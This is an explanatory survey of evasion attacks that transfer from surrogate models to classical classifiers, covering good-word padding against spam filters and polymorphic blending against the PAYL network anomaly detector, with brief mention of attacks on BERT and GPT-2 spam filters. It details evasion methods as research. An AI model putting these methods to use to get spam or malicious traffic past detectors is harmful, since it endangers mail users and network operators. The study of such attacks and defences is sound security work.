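# Evading a classifier through a surrogate model: when and why attacks transfer between classical classifiers

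## Classifiers, surrogates and how transfer is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, malicious and harmless software, or the ten handwritten digits. Machine learning builds classifiers from labelled examples. Someone who benefits from a wrong label, such as a spammer, has a reason to alter inputs until the classifier mislabels them. This is called an *evasion attack* when the classifier is already trained and the attacker doesn't touch its training data. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates early demonstrations against spam filters to 2004.

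The most direct way to design an evasion attack is to inspect the classifier's internals and compute which changes to an input matter most, but owners of deployed classifiers rarely allow that. An attacker can instead train a second classifier on similar data, find changes that fool it, and send the altered inputs to the real one. The classifier the attacker wants to fool is the *target*, and the one the attacker trains is the *surrogate* (some papers write "substitute"). When an input crafted on the surrogate also fools the target, the attack *transfers*. According to NIST, researchers used such a surrogate, or shadow model, to get past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint.

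It isn't obvious that an attack built on the surrogate should also fool the target, since the two classifiers may share no training examples and may even come from different learning algorithms. Some attacks transfer nearly every time and others hardly ever, and researchers have spent more than a decade working out why.

### A score and a threshold

A classifier works on a list of numbers called features, such as how often each word occurs in an email or how bright each pixel is in an image. A 28-by-28 image of a digit gives 784 features. From this list, written x, the classifier computes a score g(x) and compares it with a threshold. The paper that introduced surrogate evasion of support vector machines, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013), sets the threshold at zero. A negative score means "legitimate", and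 any other score means "malicious". The points where the label changes form the *decision boundary*. With more than two classes, there is usually one score per class, and the classifier chooses the class with the highest score.

Learning algorithms differ in the kind of score they can produce. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. Its boundary is flat (a line with two features, a plane with three). A linear support vector machine (SVM) also uses a weighted sum plus a constant, but it is trained to find the flat boundary with the widest margin between the classes. An SVM with an RBF kernel instead adds up similarities between x and certain training examples, called support vectors. Each support vector raises or lowers the score, with less effect the farther it is from x, so the boundary can curve and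 even close around a cluster of points.

A decision tree applies a sequence of yes-or-no tests to single features, such as whether a pixel is darker than 0.4, and assigns the label it reaches at the end. A random forest takes a vote among many trees, each trained on a different random sample. The nearest-neighbour method has no real training stage. It stores the examples and gives a new input the most common label among the k closest ones.

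Neural networks stack layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a nonlinear function, which lets the network form curved boundaries between classes. The networks in the classical studies are small by current standards. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) used a network with two hidden layers of 50 units each.

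### Regularization

A flexible learner can fit its training data so closely that it also fits the quirks. The usual remedy is regularization, which makes the score smoother by training the model to minimize its errors plus a penalty on large weights.

The settings that control it don't all turn the same way, which is a steady source of confusion. In SVMs and logistic regression the setting C multiplies the error term, so a *smaller* C means stronger regularization. In a ridge classifier, which fits a linear score by least squares, the setting α multiplies the penalty, and weight decay does the same job in a neural network; for both, larger means stronger. Trees have no weights to shrink, but a cap on their depth has a similar effect. Demontis and colleagues trained two versions of each learner on images of eights and nines:

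| Learner | Setting | Weakly regularized | Strongly regularized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | C | 100 | 0.01 |
| RBF SVM | C | 100 | 1 |
| Logistic regression | C | 10 | 1 |
| Ridge classifier | α | 1 | 10 |
| Neural network | weight decay | 0 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (30 trees) | maximum depth | no limit | 8 |

In each row, the weakly regularized version has the higher *complexity*, meaning more capacity to fit its training data. We can't use these settings to compare complexity across rows, such as between the network with weight decay of 0.01 and the SVM with C at 1.

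### Gradients and budgets

To change an input efficiently, an attacker needs to know which features matter. The *loss* is a number that is low when the score agrees with the true label and high when it doesn't. The *input gradient* lists how fast the loss rises as each feature increases. To increase the loss, the attacker raises features with large positive entries, lowers those with large negative entries, and leaves alone those with entries near zero.

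For a linear classifier the gradient of the score is just the list of weights, the same at every input. For an RBF SVM it varies from place to place and fades to almost nothing far from all the support vectors, where an attacker has little slope to follow. For a neural network the chain rule of calculus gives it layer by layer. Trees and nearest neighbours offer no useful gradient, since their output is flat almost everywhere and then jumps. (SVMs sit awkwardly here. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, list them as non-differentiable, although Biggio and colleagues had already written down the gradient of an SVM's score. The score is what an evasion attack follows.)

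The attacker also works under a *perturbation budget*, ε, which caps the size of the change. There are three common ways to measure size. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all features, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one feature. If an attacker brightens one pixel by 0.3 and another by 0.4, the change measures 0.7 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 0.4 in ℓ∞.

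The best attack step depends on the norm used to limit the perturbation. Demontis and colleagues derive the step for each norm by approximating the loss as linear near the input. Under ℓ2, the attacker moves the input a distance ε along the gradient. Under ℓ∞, the attacker changes every feature by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. Under ℓ1, the attacker puts the whole change into the features where the gradient is largest, so a few pixels change a lot and the rest stay the same.

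Values of ε in different norms are not directly comparable. Papernot and colleagues attacked digit images with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. If all 784 pixels change by 0.3, the ℓ2 change is 8.4, well above the ℓ2 budgets of 0 to 5 that Demontis and colleagues used on the same kind of image.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives a practical reason for limiting attacks with a norm, even though a real spammer obeys no such limit. A slightly altered seven is still a seven, so researchers can score the attack without paying people to relabel the images. Goodfellow considers the norm budget a toy game for basic research and a poor model of real security problems. In malware detection, for instance, the important constraint is that the altered program must still run. Biggio and colleagues faced a similar constraint with malicious PDF files,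 where an attacker can add content but can't feasibly remove any.

### What the attacker knows

Biggio and colleagues list what an attacker might know: some or all of the training data, the features, the type of learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and the target's outputs for inputs the attacker chooses. An attacker with *perfect knowledge* knows the features, the algorithm and the parameters, and needs no surrogate. Their *limited-knowledge* attacker knows the features and the algorithm type but neither the parameters nor the training data, and must collect similar data elsewhere.

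Other authors define black-box attacks differently. Demontis and colleagues call an attack black-box when the attacker knows the features but doesn't know the type of algorithm and can't query the target. NIST reserves "black-box" for attackers with minimal knowledge, though they may send queries, and gives knowledge of the features plus identically distributed data as a typical "gray-box" assumption. By that standard, the black-box attacker of Demontis and colleagues is a gray-box one. Goodfellow had already complained that papers use "black box" inconsistently and urged researchers to state what access they give the attacker.

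Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, sort 164 published attacks on image classifiers by whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt, what each query returns (only a label, a few top scores or all of them), and how good and how plentiful the attacker's own data are. The hardest case is an attacker who can't query at all, such as a malware author who gets only one attempt at the victim's scanner.

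The attacker first gathers examples of the kind the target handles and labels them, either with their true classes or, where queries are possible, with the labels the target returns. The attacker then trains a surrogate on these examples. To disguise an input, the attacker computes the surrogate's gradient with respect to that input, takes a step that raises the loss, and moves the result back within the limit on changes if the step exceeded it. The attacker repeats this until the loss stops rising, which typically took about a hundred rounds in the experiments of Demontis and colleagues. Only the final version of the input goes to the target. If the target is a forest, which has no gradient to follow, the surrogate can be a different kind of model that has one.

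An attacker who trains the surrogate on independent data depends somewhat on luck, as Goodfellow puts it, whereas one who trains it to mimic the target's answers can raise the transfer rate with more effort.

### How far past the boundary to go

A *minimum-distance* attack looks for the smallest change that makes the surrogate err, so it stops just across the surrogate's boundary. A *maximum-confidence* attack spends the whole budget and pushes the score as deep into the wrong class as ε allows. (*AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, uses the names "minimum-norm" and "fixed-budget".)

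Suppose that, in some direction, the surrogate's boundary lies 2.0 units from the input and the target's boundary lies 2.3 units away. A minimum-distance attack stops just beyond 2.0, so the target still classifies the input correctly. An attack that goes 5 units in the same direction will normally cross both boundaries. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured these distances and found that two classifiers' boundaries are usually closer to each other than the input is to the boundary, so a modest overshoot is often enough. Biggio and colleagues had also argued for going further past the boundary, because a classifier's owner can defeat an attack that barely crosses it by adjusting the threshold slightly.

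Experiments on neural networks support this. The attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) has a setting, κ, that controls how strongly the surrogate must misclassify the altered input. Transfer success rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. *TREND* (2020) reports poor transfer for the same attack with κ at 0, and for DeepFool, another minimum-distance method. Raising κ improved transfer but also made the changes to the input larger.

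*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives perhaps the clearest example of a larger budget improving transfer while barely changing success on the surrogate. In its tests on ImageNet photographs, doubling the ℓ∞ budget from 8 to 16, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, raised the number of images that fooled the surrogate by less than 1%, because nearly all the images that could fool it already did. The number that also fooled the target rose by more than 20%.

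One attack may transfer better than another only because its perturbation is larger. But even the largest perturbation the budget allows can fail if it raises the surrogate's loss without raising the target's. This is why later work measures gradient alignment, the angle between the two classifiers' input gradients.

### Three transfer rates from one experiment

Suppose an attack alters 1,000 inputs, and 500 of them fool the surrogate, which had labelled all 500 correctly before the attack. The target mislabels 300 of the 1,000 altered inputs, including 280 of the 500 that fooled the surrogate. Before the attack, the target had already mislabelled 60 of those 280 and had labelled the rest of the 500 correctly. What is the transfer rate?

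One answer is 30%, which is the target's 300 errors divided by all 1,000 inputs. This is the target's error rate under attack, and it suits an attacker who sends every input without selecting the most promising ones. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark of transfer attacks, computes success this way.

Another way to calculate the transfer rate gives 56%, or 280 out of 500. This figure applies to an attacker who tests each input on the surrogate and sends only those that fool it. Kurakin and colleagues define their transfer rate this way, and *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) lists it separately from plain error as the "untargeted transfer rate".

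But the attack did not cause 60 of those 280 errors. Removing them from both counts leaves 220 out of 440, or 50%. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *LOTOS*, use this version, counting only inputs that both classifiers labelled correctly before the attack and that then fooled the surrogate. They prefer it to the joint probability of all these events (here 220 out of 1,000, or 22%) because the joint probability also depends on the accuracy of both classifiers and on how well the attack works on the surrogate.

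Papers also define the transfer rate in other ways, and the field has not settled on one. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) computes it over the manipulated images that the target classified correctly before the attack, whether or not the attack fooled the surrogate. To compute that rate for the example above, we would also need to know how many of the other 500 inputs the target misclassified before the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) computes the rate over the whole dataset and, to compare targets that differ in robustness, also divides it by the success rate of a direct attack on the same target. If a direct attack fooled the target on 750 of the 1,000 inputs, the 30% would become 40%.

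Papers also differ in what they count as an error. Suya and colleagues compare the target's label with the true one. Papernot and colleagues formally define transfer as any change in the target's label, even if the original label was wrong, but the rates they report are shares of crafted inputs that the target misclassifies. For their comparisons within one learning technique, they tuned most attacks until almost every input fooled the surrogate, so the 30% and 56% kinds of rate are nearly equal. This tuning does not correct for inputs that the target already misclassified before the attack. Demontis and colleagues define transferability as the target's loss on the attacked input rather than as a rate.

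How transfer is measured can change a conclusion. Kurakin and colleagues published two sets of figures for attacks between two networks of the same design, trained from different random starts. Among images that fooled the surrogate, a one-step attack also fooled the target 56% of the time and a many-step version 46%. Over all 1,000 images, the target mislabelled 52% under the one-step attack and 51% under the many-step one. A third method, which takes many steps towards the class the surrogate rates least likely, had a rate of 13% by the first measure and 32% by the second. Most of that 32% is probably ordinary error, since a network of this design mislabels about 22% of unaltered images.

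## Spam filters, 2004 to 2005: word lists drawn from public text

The earliest well-measured transfers come from spam, where the attacker's surrogate was a table of word frequencies. In a *good word attack*, a spammer leaves the sales pitch unchanged and adds words typical of legitimate mail, hoping they outweigh the suspicious ones. Spammers still do this. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports that more than a million phishing emails since April 2026 were padded with harmless text that filters process but readers never see.

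In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many words such an attack needs and how much that number falls when the spammer can test messages on the filter.

### Two filters with the same form

They attacked two kinds of filter. A naive Bayes filter estimates how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and treats the words in a message as independent of one another (this is the naive part). The odds that a message is spam are then a product with one factor per word, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

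log odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The filter gives each word a fixed weight, the natural log of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate messages. If a word appears in 1 of every 1,000 spams and 1 of every 100 legitimate messages, the ratio is 0.1 and the weight is about −2.3. A word ten times as common in spam as in legitimate messages gets about +2.3. The filter adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

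A maximum entropy (maxent) filter is the same as logistic regression when there are two classes and each feature records whether a word is present. It has the same form as naive Bayes, but naive Bayes sets each weight from that word's own counts, while maxent training adjusts all the weights together to get the labels right. A word that adds little to the evidence from other words may therefore end up with a small maxent weight. Against either filter, the spammer wants the words with the most negative weights.

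Lowd and Meek trained both filters on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail volunteers, all from before May 2004. Just under 290,000 features occurred often enough to keep, including some from the message headers. The test set was 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of May. Lowd and Meek set each filter's threshold so that it wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail. Part of this high rate is labelling error, and a brief trial at 5% gave filters that were easier to attack. Without an attack, maxent missed 31% fewer spams than naive Bayes.

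To compare the two sets of weights, Lowd and Meek rescaled them so that the median blocked spam scored exactly 1 above the threshold. A word with weight −0.01 then moves that message 1% of the way to the threshold, and any list of words whose weights sum to −1 gets half of the blocked spam through. They report how many words are needed to reach that 50% success rate.

### Three lists that need no queries

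The crudest list consists of random dictionary words. A better one takes the most frequent words in ordinary English, as a substitute for other people's legitimate mail, which a spammer can't easily get. A third list ranks words by how frequent they are in ordinary English relative to spam, which is easy to collect. Lowd and Meek took their spam from a public archive and their English from four sources: Reuters news articles from 1987, the written and spoken parts of the British National Corpus, and a list of the most common words in USENET discussion groups in 1992.

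| Word list | Source of English | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maxent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Dictionary | backfires | backfires |
| Most frequent | Reuters | 1,350 | 1,420 |
| Most frequent | Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 |
| Most frequent | Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 |
| Most frequent | USENET | 898 | 845 |
| Highest frequency ratio | Reuters | 112 | 735 |
| Highest frequency ratio | Written English | 133 | 305 |
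| Highest frequency ratio | Spoken English | 159 | 256 |
| Highest frequency ratio | USENET | 257 | 149 |

These figures are extrapolations from the typical weight of a word in each list, and some exceed the length of the list itself.

Random words made a message look *more* like spam. By 2004 most email was spam and a good deal of it already contained random words, so the average dictionary word had become weak evidence of spam. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes a similar failure in an earlier test on POPFile, another Bayesian filter, where only 0.04% of spams padded with random words got through. Frequent words do make a message look less like spam, but many of them are frequent in spam too, so each one helps very little and a spammer would have to add roughly 850 to 2,100 of them. Ranking words by frequency ratio removes those that both kinds of text share,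 which reduces the number needed to 112 for naive Bayes and 149 for maxent with the best source for each.

### Why the frequency ratio is a surrogate

The ratio the spammer computes is almost the same as the one in the naive Bayes formula. Lowd and Meek point out that an attacker with the filter's own training data and settings could recover its weights exactly this way. Without that data, the attacker substitutes newswire for Hotmail users' legitimate mail and a public archive for their spam. The result is a surrogate, a naive Bayes classifier trained on roughly similar data. Since a linear classifier's gradient is its weights, choosing the top-ranked words is also the simplest form of the gradient attack, with a budget counted in words.

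Against the maxent filter, the same list is a cross-technique attack, since the surrogate and the target come from different learning algorithms. The attack still works, but the source of the English text matters far more than it does against naive Bayes. It takes 149 words from the best source and 735 from the worst. The four sources also rank in opposite order for the two filters. Reuters is best against naive Bayes and worst against maxent, while USENET is worst against naive Bayes and best against maxent.

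Lowd and Meek report that the best source for one filter is the worst for the other, but don't explain why. The difference may come from how the filters set their weights. Naive Bayes can give a sizeable weight to a word that appears only a few times in the training data, if every appearance is in legitimate mail. In maxent, regularization keeps a rare word's weight small because few examples support a larger one. The Reuters ranking probably favours words that are common in news but rare in any kind of email, which carry more weight in naive Bayes than in maxent. The USENET list began with only 865 very common words. Such words appear in enough messages to support larger weights in maxent, but their frequencies in legitimate mail and spam differ less, so each has a smaller weight in naive Bayes.

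The USENET list was also shorter than the others (250 words against 1,000), which makes the comparison harder to interpret. But length can't fully explain the reversal, because the written and spoken lists were equally long and show the same reversal on a smaller scale.

### What queries add

A spammer with an account behind the filter can test which words help spam pass. Lowd and Meek's method starts with one legitimate message and one spam, and changes the first into the second a word at a time until the label flips, which leaves a message that only just counts as spam. The attacker then adds each dictionary word to that message in turn, and any word that makes it pass is a good word. With lists built this way, the attack needed 59 words against naive Bayes, after about 3,100 queries, and 20 against maxent, after about 4,300.

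A more thorough version also ranks the good words by testing which can cancel out known spam words. It brought the numbers down to 29 and 9, but took 61,982 queries for naive Bayes and 68,987 for maxent. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test emails reasonable for getting 10 million spams delivered, but say that even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

Naive Bayes is somewhat easier to beat than maxent without queries, needing fewer than 300 words from any of the four sources, but maxent is much easier to beat when the attacker can query the filter. The most negative weight in maxent was −0.63 on the rescaled measure, so one feature covered 63% of the distance to the threshold, while the most negative weight in naive Bayes was −0.13. The word-frequency surrogate mostly missed maxent's strongly negative features. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*,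 also found maxent easier to beat on the Hotmail data, using an algorithm that disguises a single message in as few changes as it can. With the full dictionary, the algorithm made a median of 23 changes to get past naive Bayes and 10 to get past maxent.

Stronger regularization made the weak spots smaller. The penalty in maxent training comes from a Gaussian prior, an assumption that weights cluster around zero, and a smaller variance means a stronger penalty. When Lowd and Meek cut the variance from 0.1 to 0.01, each attack needed 60% to 100% more words and up to three times as many queries. Even so, the filter remained easier to attack than naive Bayes. They thought a still tighter prior might help further, at some cost in accuracy on ordinary mail. They give this result with the query attacks, so it tells us that the good words lost strength, and leaves open how much worse a guessed list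 would have done. (Demontis and colleagues later tested the effect of a target's regularization on transfer itself.)

### Retraining, and what it costs

Lowd and Meek found only frequent retraining to be an effective defence. They tested it against the word lists found with queries, adding up to 100 words to each spam message until it got through. Before retraining, the naive Bayes filter blocked 87% less spam when attacked with the ranked lists, and the maxent filter blocked 99.9% less. With the unranked lists, the reductions were 63% and 99.8%.

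They then padded the spam in half of the test set, added those 5,000 messages to the training data in multiple copies, and retrained both filters. On the other half, padded from the same lists, the filters came within 1.4% of the amount of spam they had blocked before any attack. This recovery is slightly overstated because they chose the number of copies based on performance on the test data. The larger problem is that the attacker in this test didn't search for new words after the filters changed.

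Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, ran into the same limit on a public corpus of 36,674 emails. They ranked words by frequency ratio and added 500 of them to half of the spam. The share of all spam caught fell from about 98% to 57% for logistic regression, 53% for an SVM and 50% for naive Bayes. Since the other half of the spam was untouched, nearly all of the padded half must have got past naive Bayes. Only about a tenth of the added words were even among the filters' features. (Their list came from the same corpus as the filters' training mail, so it was a closer surrogate than old newswire.)

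Retraining on spam with 10 added words raised the logistic regression figure by about a third. When the training spam had 30 or more added words, padding began to make spam easier to detect. But Jorgensen and colleagues warn that retraining works only if later spam reuses the words in the training set.

Retraining on padded spam can also hurt legitimate mail, because the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. In *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) added about 100 common English words to every spam message in a small corpus, in both the training and the test mail. Their naive Bayes filter caught all the spam, but the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 85% to 67%. A hostile sender can cause this harm on purpose. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter practically useless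 by sending emails full of dictionary words, though these emails made up only 1% of its training messages.

Another defense is to use a classifier with no negative weights, as *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proposes, so that no added word can lower the spam score. Jorgensen and colleagues had already tried a similar defense, a logistic regression filter that used only spam-like words. Padding had no effect on it, but it never caught more than 72% of spam.

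### The same words against SpamBayes and CRM114

A year before Lowd and Meek's study, Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), tried the same padding on two filters in real use, SpamBayes and CRM114. They trained both on the same 3,000 spams and 3,000 legitimate emails from public collections. They then added between 10 and 400 words to one very short spam, an advertisement for removing spyware. For each number of added words, they made 1,000 versions with random dictionary words and 1,000 with words from a list of common English words, after removing the spammy ones.

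SpamBayes labels each message spam, legitimate or unsure. With 50 common words added, it labelled 984 of the 1,000 versions unsure. With 100, it labelled 943 legitimate, and with 200, it labelled all of them legitimate. Dictionary words also worked, but about four times as many were needed. Training SpamBayes on the original, unpadded spam helped only slightly. CRM114 caught every version, however many words were added, and common words tended to raise the spam score it gave.

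The most likely explanation is that the two filters use different features. SpamBayes scores words separately. *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy* (2004), by CRM114's author, Yerazunis, describes a method that slides a five-word window along the text and scores combinations of the words inside it. In one version, a five-word combination carries 256 times the weight of a single word. Random common words placed together form combinations that hardly ever occur in real mail, so they do little to make a message look legitimate. An attacker can't use a table of single-word frequencies to find combinations that would. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, however, because SpamBayes trained on every message and CRM114 only on its own mistakes. Wittel and Wu called for a test that varied such factors one at a time.

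Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, expected isolated words to also be less effective against filters built on the language models BERT and GPT-2, which take account of word order. So they used a surrogate SVM to find good words and also wrote sentences containing them. They report that both filters were vulnerable to the attack.

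Wittel and Wu's result surprised the SpamBayes developers, because common words should score near neutral and drop out of the calculation. They discussed it in September 2004 in a mailing-list thread, *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*. Kenny Pitt suspected that 3,000 public emails contain many more common words than one person's mail does, and noted that the test spam had lost nearly all its headers, which the filter also uses. Jeff Epler looked up the 100 most common English words in his own filter's database and found that some scored as very spammy and few scored as more than slightly innocent. Tony Meyer objected to training on every message, to taking spam and legitimate mail from different collections, and to removing spammy words from the list by hand.

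Meyer then reran the test. On public collections like those in the paper, SpamBayes did badly again. With 100 common words added, it labelled 781 of 1,000 versions legitimate and none spam. On his own mail, with the same base spam, he tried three ways of training the filter and seven lengths of padding. SpamBayes labelled none of those 21,000 messages legitimate, but it labelled many unsure, including 903 of 1,000 in the worst case.

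This evidence comes from one developer's mailbox, but it fits a 2002 argument by the programmer Paul Graham, which Graham-Cumming quotes. Graham argued that the best words for getting past a personal filter are the names of the recipient's friends and the vocabulary of the recipient's work, which a spammer doesn't know. In Lowd and Meek's experiment, by contrast, Hotmail's users shared a single filter trained on everyone's mail, which general English resembles much more closely. Even a personal filter may be vulnerable to an attacker who researches the recipient. In Graham-Cumming's *spam classification breaker* (2004), a newsgroup exchange about an attack that had required sending 10,000 test emails to one user, Skip Montanaro pointed out that the attacker could instead have picked words from the victim's web pages and public posts.

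## Network intrusion detectors: copying the profile of normal traffic

A spammer rarely gets to read the recipient's legitimate mail, but someone attacking a computer network may already control a machine that exchanges ordinary traffic with the target. The attacker can watch this traffic, which is much better surrogate data than old newswire.

Intrusion detection systems look for malicious traffic in two main ways. A signature-based detector compares traffic with patterns from known attacks, so it can miss *polymorphic* code, which changes its appearance every time it is sent. An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm when traffic differs too much from it. It catches ordinary polymorphic code more easily, because the altered copies still don't resemble normal traffic.

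### How PAYL scores a packet

*Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection* (Wang and Stolfo, 2004) describes an anomaly detector called PAYL. It examines the payload of each packet, meaning the content without the addressing information. Each byte in the payload has one of 256 values, and PAYL learns the mean and standard deviation of each value's frequency in normal traffic. It keeps separate profiles for different services and packet lengths, because a short web request and a long one contain different mixtures of bytes.

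A new packet's score is its distance from the matching profile:

score = Σ |frequency in the packet − average frequency| / (standard deviation + α)

The sum runs over all 256 byte values, and α is a constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the letter "e" normally makes up 5% of a payload, with a standard deviation of 1%. If it makes up 8% of a new packet, it adds about 3 to the score. A byte value that never occurred in training has a standard deviation of zero, so even a few appearances can raise the score a lot. Malicious code tends to contain many such values, while web requests consist mostly of printable characters.

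PAYL raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 256 lets the frequency of each byte value differ from its mean by one standard deviation on average. This basic version is the 1-gram model. A 2-gram model does the same with pairs of adjacent bytes, so it captures some of the order in which bytes appear.

PAYL trains only on normal examples, unlike a spam filter, but it still has a score, a threshold and a decision boundary. Wang and Stolfo report that in one test it reached nearly 100% accuracy on web traffic with 0.1% false alarms. They expected PAYL to resist imitation because an attacker would have to monitor a particular site's traffic for a long time to learn its normal distribution.

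### The blending attack

Fogla, Sharif and colleagues (2006) tested that expectation in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*. Their attacker controls a machine that legitimately communicates with the target and knows which kind of detector protects it. The attacker records some normal packets sent to the target and fits a profile to them with the detector's own modelling technique. The paper calls this the *artificial profile*. The attacker then re-encodes the malicious code and adds filler until the attack packet's byte frequencies match the artificial profile.

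The recorded packets are the surrogate data, and the artificial profile is the surrogate model. The attack transfers if a packet that scores low against the artificial profile also scores below the threshold on the real detector. This attacker has what Biggio and colleagues call limited knowledge.

The attacker doesn't know the threshold either, and can only guess roughly what rate of false alarms the detector's owner would accept. It therefore makes sense to get as close as possible to the centre of the artificial profile, for the same reason that a maximum-confidence attack goes well past the surrogate's boundary.

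The surrogate doesn't have to be very accurate. Fogla and colleagues point out that, in principle, one normal packet could be enough. If the attacker copied its statistics exactly, the detector couldn't flag the copy without also raising a false alarm on the original. To evade this kind of detector, an attacker needs to find only one point inside the normal region and doesn't have to know where the rest of the boundary lies.

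### How much traffic the attacker needed

The first version of this experiment appeared in *Advanced Polymorphic Worms*, a 2004 report by Kolesnikov, Dagon and Lee. They trained PAYL on several days of traffic from a university network and checked that it raised alarms during a vulnerability scan. As a control, they shaped a worm to a made-up profile, and PAYL raised an alarm. It raised none when they shaped the worm to the first 1,000 web requests recorded on the same network. Evasion therefore required surrogate data that resembled the target's.

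Kolesnikov and colleagues also considered two other anomaly detectors. NETAD, which they modified to read whole packets, gave the blended packet a score in the normal range. They couldn't obtain the other, a service-specific detector, so they argued from its formulas, without running it, that the attack would evade it.

Fogla and colleagues measured the attack on PAYL in more detail. They collected about 15 days of web traffic arriving at their department in November 2004. They trained the detector on the first 14 days, about 4.4 million packets, and gave the attacker access to the last day. They built profiles for packet lengths of 418, 730 and 1,460 bytes.

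The attacker checked the artificial profile after every second packet and stopped once it was barely changing. For the 1-gram model this took 8 packets at each of the two shorter lengths and 14 at the longest. For the 2-gram model it took 20, 18 and 40 packets at the same lengths. The detector's own profile for 418-byte packets came from 16,490 packets, so the attacker had used about a thousandth as much data. This was far less monitoring than Wang and Stolfo had in mind.

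Fogla and colleagues used CLET as a baseline. This public tool encodes malicious code and adds filler to bring the byte frequencies closer to normal, but it doesn't replace the code's own bytes with ones common in normal traffic. They found thresholds at which PAYL caught every CLET attack, and the blended attacks scored far below those thresholds. This test was easy for the blended attacks to pass, because the thresholds were much higher than PAYL needed. For 418-byte packets, the 1-gram threshold was 872, but about 79 would have kept false alarms to 1%.

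A harder test sets the detector's threshold by the rate of false alarms. If the threshold is stricter, the attacker can spread the malicious code over more packets, which leaves more room for filler in each. The table gives the smallest number of packets that got the whole attack past the detector with the better of two re-encoding methods.

| False alarms allowed | 418 bytes, 1-gram | 418 bytes, 2-gram | 730 bytes, 1-gram | 730 bytes, 2-gram | 1,460 bytes, 1-gram | 1,460 bytes, 2-gram |
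|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 12 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1% | 12 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The attack got through at every setting, even when PAYL was strict enough to flag a tenth of normal packets. The results cover a single exploit, for Windows Media Services, so there is no transfer rate to compare with other studies. The real detector gave the blended packets higher scores than the artificial profile did, which is a sign of imperfect transfer, but the difference was too small to expose the attack.

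In the table, 2-gram models offer hardly any of the short-term protection that Kolesnikov and colleagues had thought they might. For the shortest packets at the two strictest settings, the attacker even needed fewer packets against the 2-gram version. The 2-gram model gave higher scores to both blended and normal packets, so the defender had to raise the threshold to keep false alarms down.

### Finding the best disguise is hard, but a good one is easy

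Code can be re-encoded in a great many ways, and Fogla and Lee (2006), in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, studied how hard it is to find the encoding that best matches a profile. They modelled the detector as a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for which byte may come next, and proved that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution can be checked quickly, but computer scientists widely believe that no method finds one quickly in every case. The proof shows that a fast method for blending would also give a fast method for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete logic problem.

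The proof gives the defender limited reassurance, because it concerns the worst case and an attacker needs only a score below the threshold. Fogla and Lee also translated blending into problems that existing software handles well. If the detector checks only which byte sequences occur, blending becomes a satisfiability problem. If it also checks their frequencies, as PAYL does, blending becomes an integer linear program, which means minimizing a weighted sum of whole-number variables under linear constraints.

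For the 1-gram model, a commercial solver took 6.5 seconds on average and came within 0.2% of the best possible solution. Its attacks scored almost the same as those from the earlier paper's simple matching rule, so that rule was already close to optimal. For the 2-gram model, Fogla and Lee used a search that makes one small improvement at a time, which took about ten minutes and usually beat the earlier method. At a 1% false alarm rate, two 730-byte packets were enough to evade the 1-gram model and three were enough to evade the 2-gram model.

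### Proposed countermeasures

Fogla and colleagues suggest detectors that examine what a payload means, such as by checking whether it contains executable code. These detectors are slower, which matters on a busy network, and they can also miss attacks. Kolesnikov and colleagues tried one that measures the longest run of executable instructions in a packet. Their worm scored 96, compared with an average of about 5 for normal web traffic, but a small change to the worm's code lowered its score to 4.

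Another suggestion is to combine several models that use independent features, so that an attack has to satisfy most of them at once. A third is to make the features unpredictable. The detector could count pairs of bytes separated by a gap chosen at random during training, instead of adjacent pairs. An attacker who knew the method but not the gap would fit the artificial profile to the wrong features. Several models with different gaps would be even harder to imitate, but the overhead would grow with the number of models. Fogla and colleagues had only preliminary results for this idea.

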